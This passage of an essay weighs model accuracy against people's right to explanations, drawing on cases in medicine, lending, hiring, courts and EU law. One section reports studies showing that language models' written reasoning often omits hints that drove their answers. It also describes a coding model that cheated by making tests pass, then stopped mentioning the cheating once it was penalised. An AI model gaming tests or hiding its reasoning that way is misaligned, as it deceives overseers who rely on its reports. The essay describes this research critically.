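Some experiments, however, have found that explanations improve decisions. In a 2024 experiment by Julian Senoner and colleagues, radiologists looked for lung lesions on chest X-rays with the help of an AI. Those who also saw a heat map of the regions that influenced the AI were 4.7 percentage points more accurate. They were more likely to follow the AI when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong, which is what warranted trust requires. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*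 describes a randomised experiment with 101 physicians, some of whom received a language model's diagnosis for radiology cases. Those who saw the model's step-by-step reasoning did better than those who saw only its diagnosis.

These physicians may have benefited because they could check the explanation against the patient's scan. If a heat map highlights a spot on the lung, a radiologist can see whether it is a lesion. If a model reports fluid at the base of the lung, she can check for it. Jabbour's clinicians could have checked too, but they needed to realise that the highlighted areas had nothing to do with pneumonia. Many hospital clinicians don't read X-rays for a living, so they may not have known how to interpret the highlighting. If so, an explanation that helps a specialist might only reassure someone else, and a hospital would have to test it on the people who will use it.

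An increase in trust is a poor reason to accept a less accurate model. If people follow more of its wrong outputs as well as more of its right ones, there may be no benefit to offset the model's extra errors. People will make fewer errors if they become better at telling right outputs from wrong ones, and researchers can count those errors by testing the model with its users.

### How a post hoc method works

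The best-known post hoc methods include SHAP and LIME, which exposed the snow behind the wolves. LIME explains one output at a time, in four steps:

1. The program makes many altered copies of the case, for example by deleting words from a doctor's note or greying out patches of an image.
2. It runs the opaque model on each copy and records the output.
3. It scores each copy by how closely it resembles the original case, so that close copies will count for more.
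4. It fits a simple model to these outputs, usually one that adds up points for a few inputs, and shows the user the points.

If *f* is the opaque model, *g* the simple one and π(*z*) the closeness score of a copy *z*, LIME chooses the *g* that makes

Σ π(*z*) × [*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*)]² + Ω(*g*)

as small as possible. The sum measures how far the simple model's outputs are from the opaque model's. Ω(*g*) is a penalty for complexity, which stops the explanation from growing too long to read.

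Suppose an opaque model gives a patient with a fever and a fast pulse a 60 per cent risk of sepsis. With only two inputs to alter, LIME needs just four versions of the case:

| Fever | Fast pulse | Model's estimate of risk |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 60% |
| No | Yes | 20% |
| Yes | No | 20% |
| No | No | 10% |

If all four rows count equally, the best-fitting sum starts at 2.5 points and adds 25 for the fever and 25 for the pulse, which gives 52.5 per cent, not 60. If the last row is given almost no weight because it is least like the patient, the sum adds about 40 points for each symptom instead. The same model output can therefore have two different explanations, depending on how the developer measured closeness. Neither explanation shows that the model reacts mostly to the combination of symptoms; either one alone adds only 10 points to the risk.

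### The case against approximations

Rudin argues that a post hoc explanation can't be completely faithful. If it matched the opaque model in every case, the hospital could use the explanation instead. An explanation that matches the model for 90 per cent of patients is wrong about the other 10 per cent, and the doctor doesn't know which patients those are.

Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability “Bait and Switch”*, illustrate the danger with an imaginary law school that admits students based on college grades and a test score. A neural network makes 6 errors on 150 applicants, and a straight line dividing the admitted from the rejected makes 9. The school uses the network to make its decisions and explains them with a straight line that approximates it. The line fits well for applicants with typical test scores, around 165. But an applicant who scored 175 would conclude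 from the line that a grade average of about 3.0 was enough, when the network requires 3.4. She could reapply with a 3.2 and be baffled when the school rejected her again.

LIME would draw a new line for the applicant, close to her own scores. Babic and Cohen think this makes matters worse, because every applicant then gets a different account of the same admissions policy. They call such explanations "insincere-by-design" and compare the applicant to a man whose date turns him down for being under six feet tall. A month later he finds out that his date is seeing someone who is five foot eight. He is under six feet tall, so the explanation fitted his case, but his height can't have been the real reason.

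The comparison seems a little harsh. A complicated model may really respond to test scores differently for different applicants, so an explanation that covers only one applicant's case is not insincere. It becomes misleading when the school lets people think it is a general rule. The school could help the applicant more simply by running the network on her application with a higher grade and telling her the result. That would describe the current network without approximation, though it would not tell her why the cutoff is there.

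Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam raised a different problem in medical imaging in 2021. A heat map may highlight part of the lung in a patient with pneumonia, but that area also contains other things, such as blood vessels and the edge of the heart. The map doesn't show which of them the model used. A doctor is likely to assume that the model used the feature she would have looked for, and so credits the model with her own reasoning. The illusion of explanatory depth makes this mistake easy, because people rarely notice gaps in their own understanding. The researchers concluded that hospitals should rely on thorough validation instead of explanations to decide whether an individual output is safe to use.

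Explanations can look convincing even when they are uninformative. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) cites a study in which post hoc methods produced reassuring explanations for untrained networks. It also cites a study in which people given empty explanations, which contained no information about the recommendation, reported about as much trust as people given real ones.

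### The defence of approximations

Joshua Hatherley and colleagues accept much of this evidence but still think post hoc explanations are useful. They point out that scientists learn a great deal from models that are literally false. Similarly, a metro map distorts distances and directions, but passengers use it to get to the right station.

Explanations have three main benefits. They can help people predict how changing the inputs would change the output, as an experiment by Xinru Wang and Ming Yin found. They can make doctors more accurate, as in Senoner's experiment. And they can help a doctor justify a decision, especially if she also knows how reliable the model is, where it tends to fail and what data its developers used.

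The experiments support the first two benefits in some settings, but the third depends heavily on the other information. A doctor who knows that a model is right 95 per cent of the time for patients like hers has good grounds for following it. It is unclear how much a heat map that may not reflect what the model used would strengthen those grounds.

Hatherley and colleagues also argue that critics hold post hoc explanations to a higher standard than the explanations people give, which are often biased and can make others overconfident. But the reason a person gives can shape their later decisions, as in the choice-blindness experiments, and a colleague can ask a doctor a follow-up question and find out that her reason was weak.

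Their practical suggestions are better than this comparison. A hospital could make doctors record their own judgment before they see the AI's output, or delay the output by 30 seconds to give them time to think. It could also show them several explanations of the same output. In the fever example, a doctor who saw fever scored at both 25 and 40 points would at least learn that neither figure was exact.

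Testing explanations for each intended use could settle some of this dispute. Passengers can trust the metro map for changing trains because it reliably gets them to the right platform, but it would mislead someone planning a walk. Similarly, a hospital can test whether a heat map helps its radiologists catch errors, and use it for that if it does. The result wouldn't show that the heat map faithfully represents the model, so an investigator looking for hidden bias would need other evidence.

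### When a language model explains itself

When a user asks a language model to explain an answer, the model generates the explanation the same way it generates any other text, by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The explanation may not describe what produced the answer, but it is likely to seem sensible because it is fluent and fits what most readers already believe.

Banks have begun to combine language models with post hoc methods. One interviewee in Evite and colleagues' study uses a language model to make SHAP values easier to read. The customer or manager then receives a rewording of an approximation, and either the approximation or the rewording could introduce a mistake. Another interviewee warned that the explanation may have little to do with the actual input, and said people must keep checking it by hand.

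Many newer language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning looks more promising than an explanation written afterwards, because the answer can depend on it. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested whether such reasoning reveals what drove the answer. They gave models the same multiple-choice questions twice, once plain and once with a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular option. If a model switched to the hinted option, the hint had probably caused the change, so the researchers checked whether the written reasoning mentioned the hint.

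The models' written reasoning usually left out the hints they had used. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned them 25 per cent of the time, and R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, 39 per cent. Reasoning that left out the hint was also longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so readers can't treat a detailed account as a sign of a faithful one.

The researchers also trained a model on questions where it could earn a reward by choosing a wrong answer that a hint pointed to. One question was which of four things increases the risk of cancer: red meat, dietary fat, fish or obesity. The hint pointed to fish. The model wrote a long argument, abruptly switched its answer from obesity to fish, and never mentioned the hint. Someone reading the argument to decide whether to trust the answer would have checked claims about diet, when the answer depended on the hint.

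This test may make written reasoning look less useful than it is. A model can copy a simple hint without working anything out, so its written reasoning need not mention the hint. Later in 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, followed up the study with hints that models could use only by working through several steps. The written reasoning then almost always showed that the model was using the hint. A model's reasoning about a long dosage calculation may therefore deserve more weight than its reasons for a diagnosis it could have reached at once. Both models Chen's team tested are well over a year old, so the percentages may not apply to current models.

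Unfaithful reasoning can still help a doctor. The physicians who read a language model's reasoning about radiology cases could compare each claim with the scan, and a true claim about the scan is useful whether or not it caused the model's answer. Unfaithful reasoning is much less useful to someone who needs to know why the model gave its answer. Suppose a language model recommends refusing a loan partly because of the applicant's foreign name, but writes only that her income is low compared with her debts. A loan officer who checks the figures may find them correct, but the bank would have to change the name on the application and run it again to see whether the name affected the recommendation.

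### What happens when plausibility earns a reward

Developers need a way to choose between explanation methods, and asking users which explanations they find convincing is easy. Suppose a model reads 1,000 X-rays, relying on real signs of disease for 900 of them and on which hospital took the X-ray for the other 100. A faithful explanation will sound sensible 900 times and absurd 100 times. Users who rate explanations by how sensible they sound will give it low marks for those 100, which are the cases where they most needed a warning. A method that named a plausible sign of disease every time would get better ratings but never warn them.

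Nobody has to intend this. A software company may just keep whichever display doctors like best, and a company that trains a language model on people's ratings may reward the model for giving reasons that sound right. In both cases, the pressure to be plausible favours an unfaithful explanation only when the true reason would have worried someone.

Training can make a model's written reasoning look better to a reader but less useful for finding out what the model is doing. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported an example in 2025. They were training a model to write computer code, and it sometimes cheated by making the tests pass without solving the problem. Its written reasoning often included an explicit plan to cheat. When the researchers penalised reasoning that mentioned cheating, the model at first cheated less. With further training, it went back to cheating often, but its reasoning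 no longer mentioned it.

Developers can reduce this pressure by testing explanations instead of asking people to rate them. They can ask users to predict what a model will do when an input changes, as Wang and Yin did, or plant errors and count how many of them users catch, as Jabbour's team did. A persuasive but empty explanation should do badly on both tests, even if people rate it highly.

Doctors would probably have rated the asthma rule poorly in a satisfaction survey, but they investigated it because it sounded absurd. A method tuned to please doctors might have attributed the asthma patients' low risk to their age or normal blood pressure, and nobody would have had a reason to ask about intensive care.

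## Whether people are owed reasons even at a cost in accuracy

A bank that hides its true reason for refusing a loan makes its mistakes harder to find. It may also wrong the applicant, even if the refusal was correct. Some philosophers think people have a right to reasons for decisions that shape their lives, and that institutions should sometimes accept more errors to give them. If they are right, premise 4 of the argument for accuracy is false, because something an explanation offers can outweigh the lives a better model would save.

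### Speaking up for oneself

In 2009, Washington, D.C., introduced a model called IMPACT to identify poorly performing teachers. The model was complex and its formula was secret, and teachers who lost their jobs couldn't find anyone to tell them why. Sarah Bax, a maths teacher, asked how the city could justify judging people by a measure it couldn't explain. Vredenburgh's *The Right to Explanation* (2022) uses cases like this to argue that people have a right to reasons. The argument has five premises:

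1. People have a strong interest in being able to speak up for themselves to those who make decisions about them.
2. Institutions that hold power over people who can't realistically avoid them are fair and legitimate only if people can do this.
3. Opaque decisions make it difficult or impossible.
4. Explanations protect this interest better than other kinds of information do.
5. The cost of giving explanations is tolerable.

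Vredenburgh calls the interest in premise 1 "informed self-advocacy", which covers having a say in what the rules are, planning one's life around them, and challenging decisions that break them. Premise 2 is most convincing for punishment, because a state can't fairly punish people for breaking a rule they had no chance to learn and obey.

Premise 4 is harder to establish, because people can sometimes challenge a decision without an explanation. Kyle Behm applied for several low-skill jobs in 2012 and 2013, and every employer turned him down after a personality test. A friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, suspected discrimination and filed a complaint. The test score gave his father enough to act on. But Vredenburgh points out that most applicants don't have a father who is a lawyer. They would need someone to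 tell them why the employer thought the test was relevant before they could see what was wrong with using it.

She has a fairly general kind of explanation in mind. Institutions should state their rules and the main reasons for them, and tell people what they would usually have to do to get a better result, but they need not reconstruct how they reached each decision. Her example is an Australian program that looked for welfare overpayments by spreading each person's yearly income evenly across the year. Suppose a fruit picker earns $26,000 in six months, then earns nothing and claims benefits for the other six. The program would assume the picker earned $1,000 every fortnight and conclude that the picker owed money for the months without income. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could show that their debts were mistaken without knowing anything more about their own cases.

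The explanation in this example also made the decisions more accurate. That is a good reason to publish a method, but it doesn't show that anyone should accept more errors to get an explanation.

### Audits, appeals and people who die

Other safeguards could serve some of the same purposes. A regulator can audit a hiring test by comparing each group's pass rate. Under US guidelines, a selection rate below 80 per cent of the highest group's is a warning sign. If a test passes 50 of every 100 men and 35 of every 100 women, the ratio is 70 per cent, and the employer may have to justify the test. An auditor can find this pattern, which no applicant could see from her own result, even if no applicant receives an explanation.

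An audit is less useful to someone who wants to know what to do next. Even if an audit had shown Bax's colleagues that IMPACT was accurate on average, they still might not have known how to keep their jobs. An appeal lets people challenge individual mistakes, but as Vredenburgh says, they need to know whether they have grounds to appeal. She wants institutions to provide free experts, much as a welfare office assigns caseworkers, so that people don't have to study every system that affects them. These experts could also notice when many clients have the same problem.

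If audits, appeals and experts can provide most of the benefits of explanations, the remaining benefits have to justify any loss of accuracy. Vredenburgh hopes there will rarely be a loss. She would let institutions use a complex model to make decisions and a simpler account of its rules to explain them. But she also says that false explanations are useless or harmful, and, as in the imaginary law school example, a simple account of a complex model can mislead an applicant who relies on it. If people can't learn how to comply with an opaque system, Vredenburgh would forbid its use in high-stakes decisions that impose harms or distribute things people are entitled to. She would accept a rougher explanation for decisions about benefits people aren't entitled to.

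A ban like this could cause deaths. Suppose that for every 10,000 patients, an opaque model would lead to 20 fewer deaths than a readable one. If the hospital uses the readable model, all 10,000 patients can have reasons, but 20 more of them die. Vredenburgh considers a burden tolerable only if nobody could reasonably reject it. Someone who would die because the hospital chose the readable model seems to have a much stronger objection than someone who would live without knowing how the opaque model reached its output.

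However, nobody knows in advance who the 20 will be. Each patient faces an extra 2 in 1,000 risk of death, and people often accept small risks for other benefits, such as when they drive across town to see a friend. A patient might reasonably accept an extra risk of one in a million in return for an explanation she could use. So premise 4 is too strong if it means that no benefit could justify any loss of accuracy. But Vredenburgh's argument gives little support to accepting a risk of 2 in 1,000, at least in medicine.

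*No right to an explanation* goes further and argues that, in most cases and for most kinds of explanation, people have no right to one. It rejects both a general right to an explanation of a specific bureaucratic decision and a right based on the idea that public institutions must justify their power to citizens in terms those citizens can accept.

### Fairness in ranking patients for a liver

A patient may want to know that she had a fair chance, even if the reasons for a decision make no difference to what she does next. Rueda, Delgado Rodríguez and colleagues (2022) make this argument in *“Just” accuracy?* against London's case for putting accuracy first. They accept that accuracy matters for producing good results, but think a fair distribution also depends on how people arrive at it.

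One example is choosing who gets a donated liver. Most countries give priority to the patients most likely to die while waiting, using a score called MELD that combines three blood-test results. The UK adopted a more complicated system that uses 28 facts, 7 about the donor and 21 about the recipient, to estimate how much each patient would benefit. Researchers have also trained neural networks to predict who will die within 90 days of a transplant. The networks have been more accurate than the simpler formulas, but they can't show how much each fact contributed to a prediction.

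Rueda and colleagues argue that a fair process must allow people to check that irrelevant facts, such as a patient's job or ethnicity, didn't affect the ranking. Deleting those facts from the data isn't enough, because a network could infer them from a combination of medical facts. If a patient dies after losing her place to someone else, people also need to be able to find out who was responsible for the ranking. An opaque network makes both harder, so Rueda and colleagues consider it procedurally unfair, though they don't rule out using one.

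MELD's history suggests that a readable formula isn't enough to prevent unfairness. One of its blood tests measures creatinine, which comes partly from muscle. Women have less muscle on average, so they tended to get lower scores than equally ill men. Everyone could see the formula, but researchers found the disadvantage by comparing outcomes for men and women on the waiting list. They could run the same comparison if a neural network set the scores. The readable formula made it easier to find the cause and correct it, and in 2023 the US transplant system adopted a version that adjusts for sex.

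A fair process doesn't always give individuals a reason. If two patients had equal claims to a liver, a hospital could draw lots. The loser would get no reason beyond chance, but she could check that nobody had rigged the draw. A patient ranked by a program may likewise need a public statement of the program's purpose and evidence from independent auditors that it isn't favouring people for irrelevant reasons.

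Rueda and colleagues recommend something close to this when an opaque model is clearly more accurate. The hospital should explain why it adopted the model, what ethical criteria guide the ranking, and how the developers tried to prevent bias. This "institutional explanation" would only partly satisfy a patient's claim to reasons, but it would do so without reducing accuracy.

They also suggest that opacity matters less if everyone will eventually get the resource. If three livers are available for three compatible patients, a hospital might as well use the most accurate way of matching them. They want more caution when some patients will go without. But accuracy matters more in that case too, because a liver wasted on a poor match could have saved someone else. A patient who gets no liver does have more to complain about, but a hospital that gave up accuracy to provide that patient with reasons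 would be putting another patient's life at risk.

### The gatecrashers

Courts sometimes seem willing to give up accuracy for something else. In one hypothetical case, 1,000 people attend a stadium event, but only ten of them bought tickets. A prosecutor charges John, who was there, with gatecrashing. She has no other evidence, but the chance that he is guilty is 99 per cent. Most people think it would be wrong to convict him on this evidence, even though they would accept a videotape that was no more reliable.

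*Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012) discusses this case alongside one about a bus. A court may hold the Blue Bus company liable for an accident if a witness who is right 70 per cent of the time says one of its buses caused it, but usually won't if the only evidence is that the company owns 70 per cent of the buses in the area. Courts aren't entirely consistent about this. In Kaminsky v. Hertz Corp. (1980), a Michigan court held Hertz liable for damage caused by a yellow truck with its logo, given that it owned 90 per cent of such trucks. But the reluctance is common enough to need explaining, and Ross notes that psychologists have found it among ordinary people as well as philosophers.

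Thomson (1986) discusses a similar accident involving a cab, where the only evidence gives a 60 per cent chance that it belonged to a company called Red Cab. She argues that evidence against a defendant needs the right causal connection to what happened. A witness's testimony has this connection if she says the cab was red because she saw a red cab. The number of cabs the company runs has no such connection to the accident, so a court that relies on that number and gets the right answer is just lucky. Thomson thinks it is unjust to hold someone liable by luck.

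Enoch and colleagues reject the causal theory of knowledge that they see behind Thomson's account and start instead from what they call sensitivity. A belief is sensitive if the person probably wouldn't have held it had it been false. If you buy a lottery ticket with a one-in-a-million chance of winning, you can't know from the odds alone that it has lost, because you would believe the same thing if it had won. You can know it from reading the winning numbers in a newspaper, even though newspapers occasionally misprint them, because you probably would have believed something different if your ticket had won. The videotape supports a sensitive belief, as the newspaper does, but the stadium figures don't, because they would count against John just as strongly if he had bought a stadium ticket.

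This explains why people distrust the stadium figures, but Enoch and colleagues don't think it justifies excluding them. They ask whether you would want your children to live under a legal system that convicts only on evidence that can give a court knowledge, or one that uses less respectable evidence but is less likely to convict an innocent person. They think choosing the first would be making a fetish of knowledge, and that a court should never accept more mistakes just to have a better kind of belief.

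They offer a more practical reason to be wary of statistics, adapted from the legal scholar Chris Sanchirico's work on character evidence. People have less reason to obey the law if the evidence against them will be the same whatever they do. Suppose a ticket costs $20 and the fine for gatecrashing is $100. If the court convicts everyone who attended, John pays $120 if he buys a ticket and $100 if he doesn't. Suppose instead that the court relies on a camera that is wrong about one person in a hundred, whether or not they paid. His expected cost is then $21 if he buys a ticket and $99 if he doesn't. Convicting people on the stadium figures would be right 99 per cent of the time at this event, but it would give people a reason to gatecrash future ones.

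### Whether the puzzle carries over to models

The objection that a model relies on statistics applies to readable models as well as opaque ones, because making a model readable doesn't turn group statistics into evidence about what one person did. In the stadium case, anyone can follow the reasoning from 990 gatecrashers to a 99 per cent chance of guilt, but the figures still don't show what a particular spectator did. Rudin compared COMPAS with a three-rule model that predicts an arrest for any man aged 18 to 20, and that model has the same problem.

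Thomson's account and sensitivity are more useful for distinguishing models that detect a present condition. Pneumonia causes a shadow on an X-ray, so a network that responds to the shadow has the right causal connection to the disease. It is also sensitive, because if the patient didn't have pneumonia, the shadow probably wouldn't be there and the output would be different. A network that relies on which hospital took the X-ray fails both tests, because the patient would have been at the same hospital either way. So insensitivity in a diagnostic model can be a sign of shortcut learning.

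Predictions about future crimes are more difficult. A crime that hasn't happened yet can't have caused anything in a defendant's record, though the same addiction might explain his past arrests and make another more likely. The prediction also isn't sensitive, because his age, past arrests and score would be the same even if he were going to stay out of trouble. But a rule against insensitive predictions would also exclude much of the reasoning of a judge who predicts his behaviour from those facts. The objection therefore applies to preventive detention in general and gives no reason to replace an accurate model with a less accurate judge.

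The argument about incentives carries over better. A bail score that counts missed court dates gives people a reason to turn up, while a score that counts age gives them none. Counting past arrests gives someone with a clean record a reason to keep it clean, but someone with a long record can't change it. These incentives only work if people know roughly what counts, so an opaque model may encourage good behaviour less, even if it predicts better. A court could reduce this problem by publishing the inputs and leaving out those that nobody can control. That might lower accuracy, but it could also prevent some offences.

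These arguments are weak in medicine. Enoch and colleagues think people aren't suspicious of statistics in some decisions about allocating resources. Expecting to be diagnosed with pneumonia whether or not she has it doesn't cause a patient to get it, and withholding a statistical diagnosis wouldn't protect her from an unjust accusation.

### Three decisions

When a doctor uses a model to diagnose a patient, the patient gets most of the benefit if it is right and most of the harm if it is wrong. She can also agree to give up an explanation for accuracy. If a tested model is more likely to find her cancer, she may reasonably prefer a better chance of survival to knowing how the model works. She still needs reasons when choosing a treatment, as Chan argues, but many of these concern what each treatment would do to her, which her doctor can explain whichever model made the diagnosis. If she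 wants a readable model anyway and the hospital has one, it can respect her choice without making anyone else worse off.

A patient's preference for a ranking she can understand doesn't justify using a less accurate one to allocate livers, because someone else may die as a result. A detailed explanation would also be of little use to her, because she can't choose her blood-test results. But she can point out a result that the hospital recorded wrongly, and she has as much right as anyone on the list to know the ranking's purpose and whether auditors have found it biased. The hospital can correct such errors and give her this information while using the most accurate model. Most jurors on the two citizens' juries took a similar view of kidney transplants.

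A court that detains a defendant harms him to protect other people. He hasn't agreed to this, and he may have done nothing wrong. If the prediction about him is mistaken, he can't prove it, because detention denies him the chance to stay out of trouble. Reasons are more useful to him than to a patient on a waiting list. He could show, for example, that an arrest on his record belonged to someone else, or that he missed a court date because he was in hospital. Without reasons, he might not know which fact to challenge. There is also a broader argument about public power. MINT Lab's *Legitimacy, Authority, Democracy, Explanation, in Oxford Studies in Political Philosophy* summarises the philosopher Seth Lazar's view that people in general must be able to know how those who govern them use their power, and to challenge it.

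A person attacked by someone the court released could object that giving the defendant reasons did nothing to protect her. The objection is serious if an opaque model would have prevented the attack. But that is hard to establish in criminal justice, because courts don't know how detained people would have behaved, and the studies Rudin cites found little difference between readable models and other methods. So the defendant has a stronger claim to reasons than either patient, and there is less evidence that meeting it would reduce accuracy much. If researchers found a large and reliable gap in accuracy, the court would have to weigh it, since a less accurate model can also detain more innocent people.

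### When doctors call treatment futile

Some decisions are hard to classify because the people making them don't give their true reason. Doctors call a treatment futile when they think it is very unlikely to help or not worth pursuing. In intensive care, this can lead them to withdraw life support. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (Prince, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026) reports that doctors sometimes tell patients a treatment is futile when the main reason for stopping is that it costs too much or uses scarce resources. A patient may find this explanation plausible because "futile" seems to mean that nobody could do more. If she knew the hospital was rationing care, she might dispute its priorities or look for treatment elsewhere.

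Prince and colleagues think AI could help with these decisions by predicting survival more accurately. They acknowledge that opaque models are a particular concern here, because poor communication about prognosis and the reasons for withdrawing treatment often starts disputes. But human prognoses near the end of life are frequently wrong, and a more accurate model could save a patient whose doctors would have given up too soon. They conclude that this benefit may outweigh the loss of transparency. They consider accuracy necessary but not sufficient. If patients would rather have relatives speak for them than a program that predicts their wishes more accurately, respect for their autonomy might rule out using the program.

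An accurate estimate of a patient's chance of survival doesn't determine what chance is too small to justify treatment. Suppose a model correctly estimates that a patient has a 2 per cent chance of leaving hospital alive. One family might want doctors to continue, while another might think the suffering isn't worth it. The hospital owes the patient's family its reason for choosing a cutoff, and it can give that reason without knowing how the model arrived at 2 per cent.

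High accuracy may also be misleading here. Suppose a model predicts that 100 patients will die, and doctors withdraw life support from all of them. If ten would have survived with treatment, the records will still show 100 deaths, and every prediction will appear correct. If developers retrain the model on those records, its predictions will become even more confident. Prince and colleagues suggest giving less weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced, and using cases where doctors continued treatment despite a poor prognosis. Until someone does this, a family has good reason to doubt the model's figure, however accurate it looks.

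### What the law requires

Laws on automated decisions already give some people a right to reasons. A legal duty could require the true reason, one the person can understand, or one that makes sense. An employer who cited the browser rule, for example, would give a true reason that the person can understand, but not one that makes sense.

Article 22 of the GDPR, the European Union's main privacy law, allows fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects only in certain circumstances, and generally lets people ask for human review and contest the result. Article 15 gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". As *explanation and the right to explanation* notes, legal scholars have disagreed about whether the GDPR creates a right to an explanation. Two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice have clarified these duties.

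The first, in December 2023, concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied scores and that lenders made the decisions. The court held that producing a score counts as an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. Without this ruling, a lender and an agency could each have said the other was responsible for explaining a refusal.

In the second case, a mobile phone company in Austria refused a woman a contract costing ten euros a month because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court ruled in February 2025 that she was entitled to learn, in a form she could understand, the procedure and principles Dun & Bradstreet had actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, but an account of how different data would have changed the result might be. If Dun & Bradstreet wanted to protect a trade secret, it had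 to show the disputed information to a court or regulator, which would decide how much she could see. The explanation must therefore be true and intelligible, but the company doesn't have to show that its reasons are sensible.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part an AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It applies even if a person made the final decision, as long as the decision seriously affects someone and the system's use is on the Act's high-risk list. The list includes credit scoring, hiring, emergency triage and some assessments of a person's risk of offending, but not diagnosis in general. The duty is again to explain clearly what happened, and it doesn't require the pattern behind an output to be plausible.

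Article 86 was due to apply from August 2026. The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amending law has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act from those duties, so the delay may not formally cover it. But Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems, so it is uncertain how far people can rely on it before the other duties begin.

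US credit law has the clearest rule about reasons that seem strange. A lender that refuses an application must tell the applicant the principal reasons, or that she can ask for them. Under the official commentary on the regulation, these must be the factors the lender actually used, even if the applicant can't see how they relate to creditworthiness. The commentary gives the age of a car as an example. So a lender can't replace a strange reason with one that sounds better. Discrimination law comes closer to requiring a sensible reason, because an employer whose hiring test disadvantages a protected group may have to show that the test is relevant to the job.

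A true reason can be too short to help. The commentary lets a lender write "length of residence" without saying whether the applicant had lived at her address for too long or not long enough. Under the scoring system Winnie Taylor described, an applicant who had lived at her address for two years would probably read the notice and decide to stay, even though moving would have raised her score immediately.
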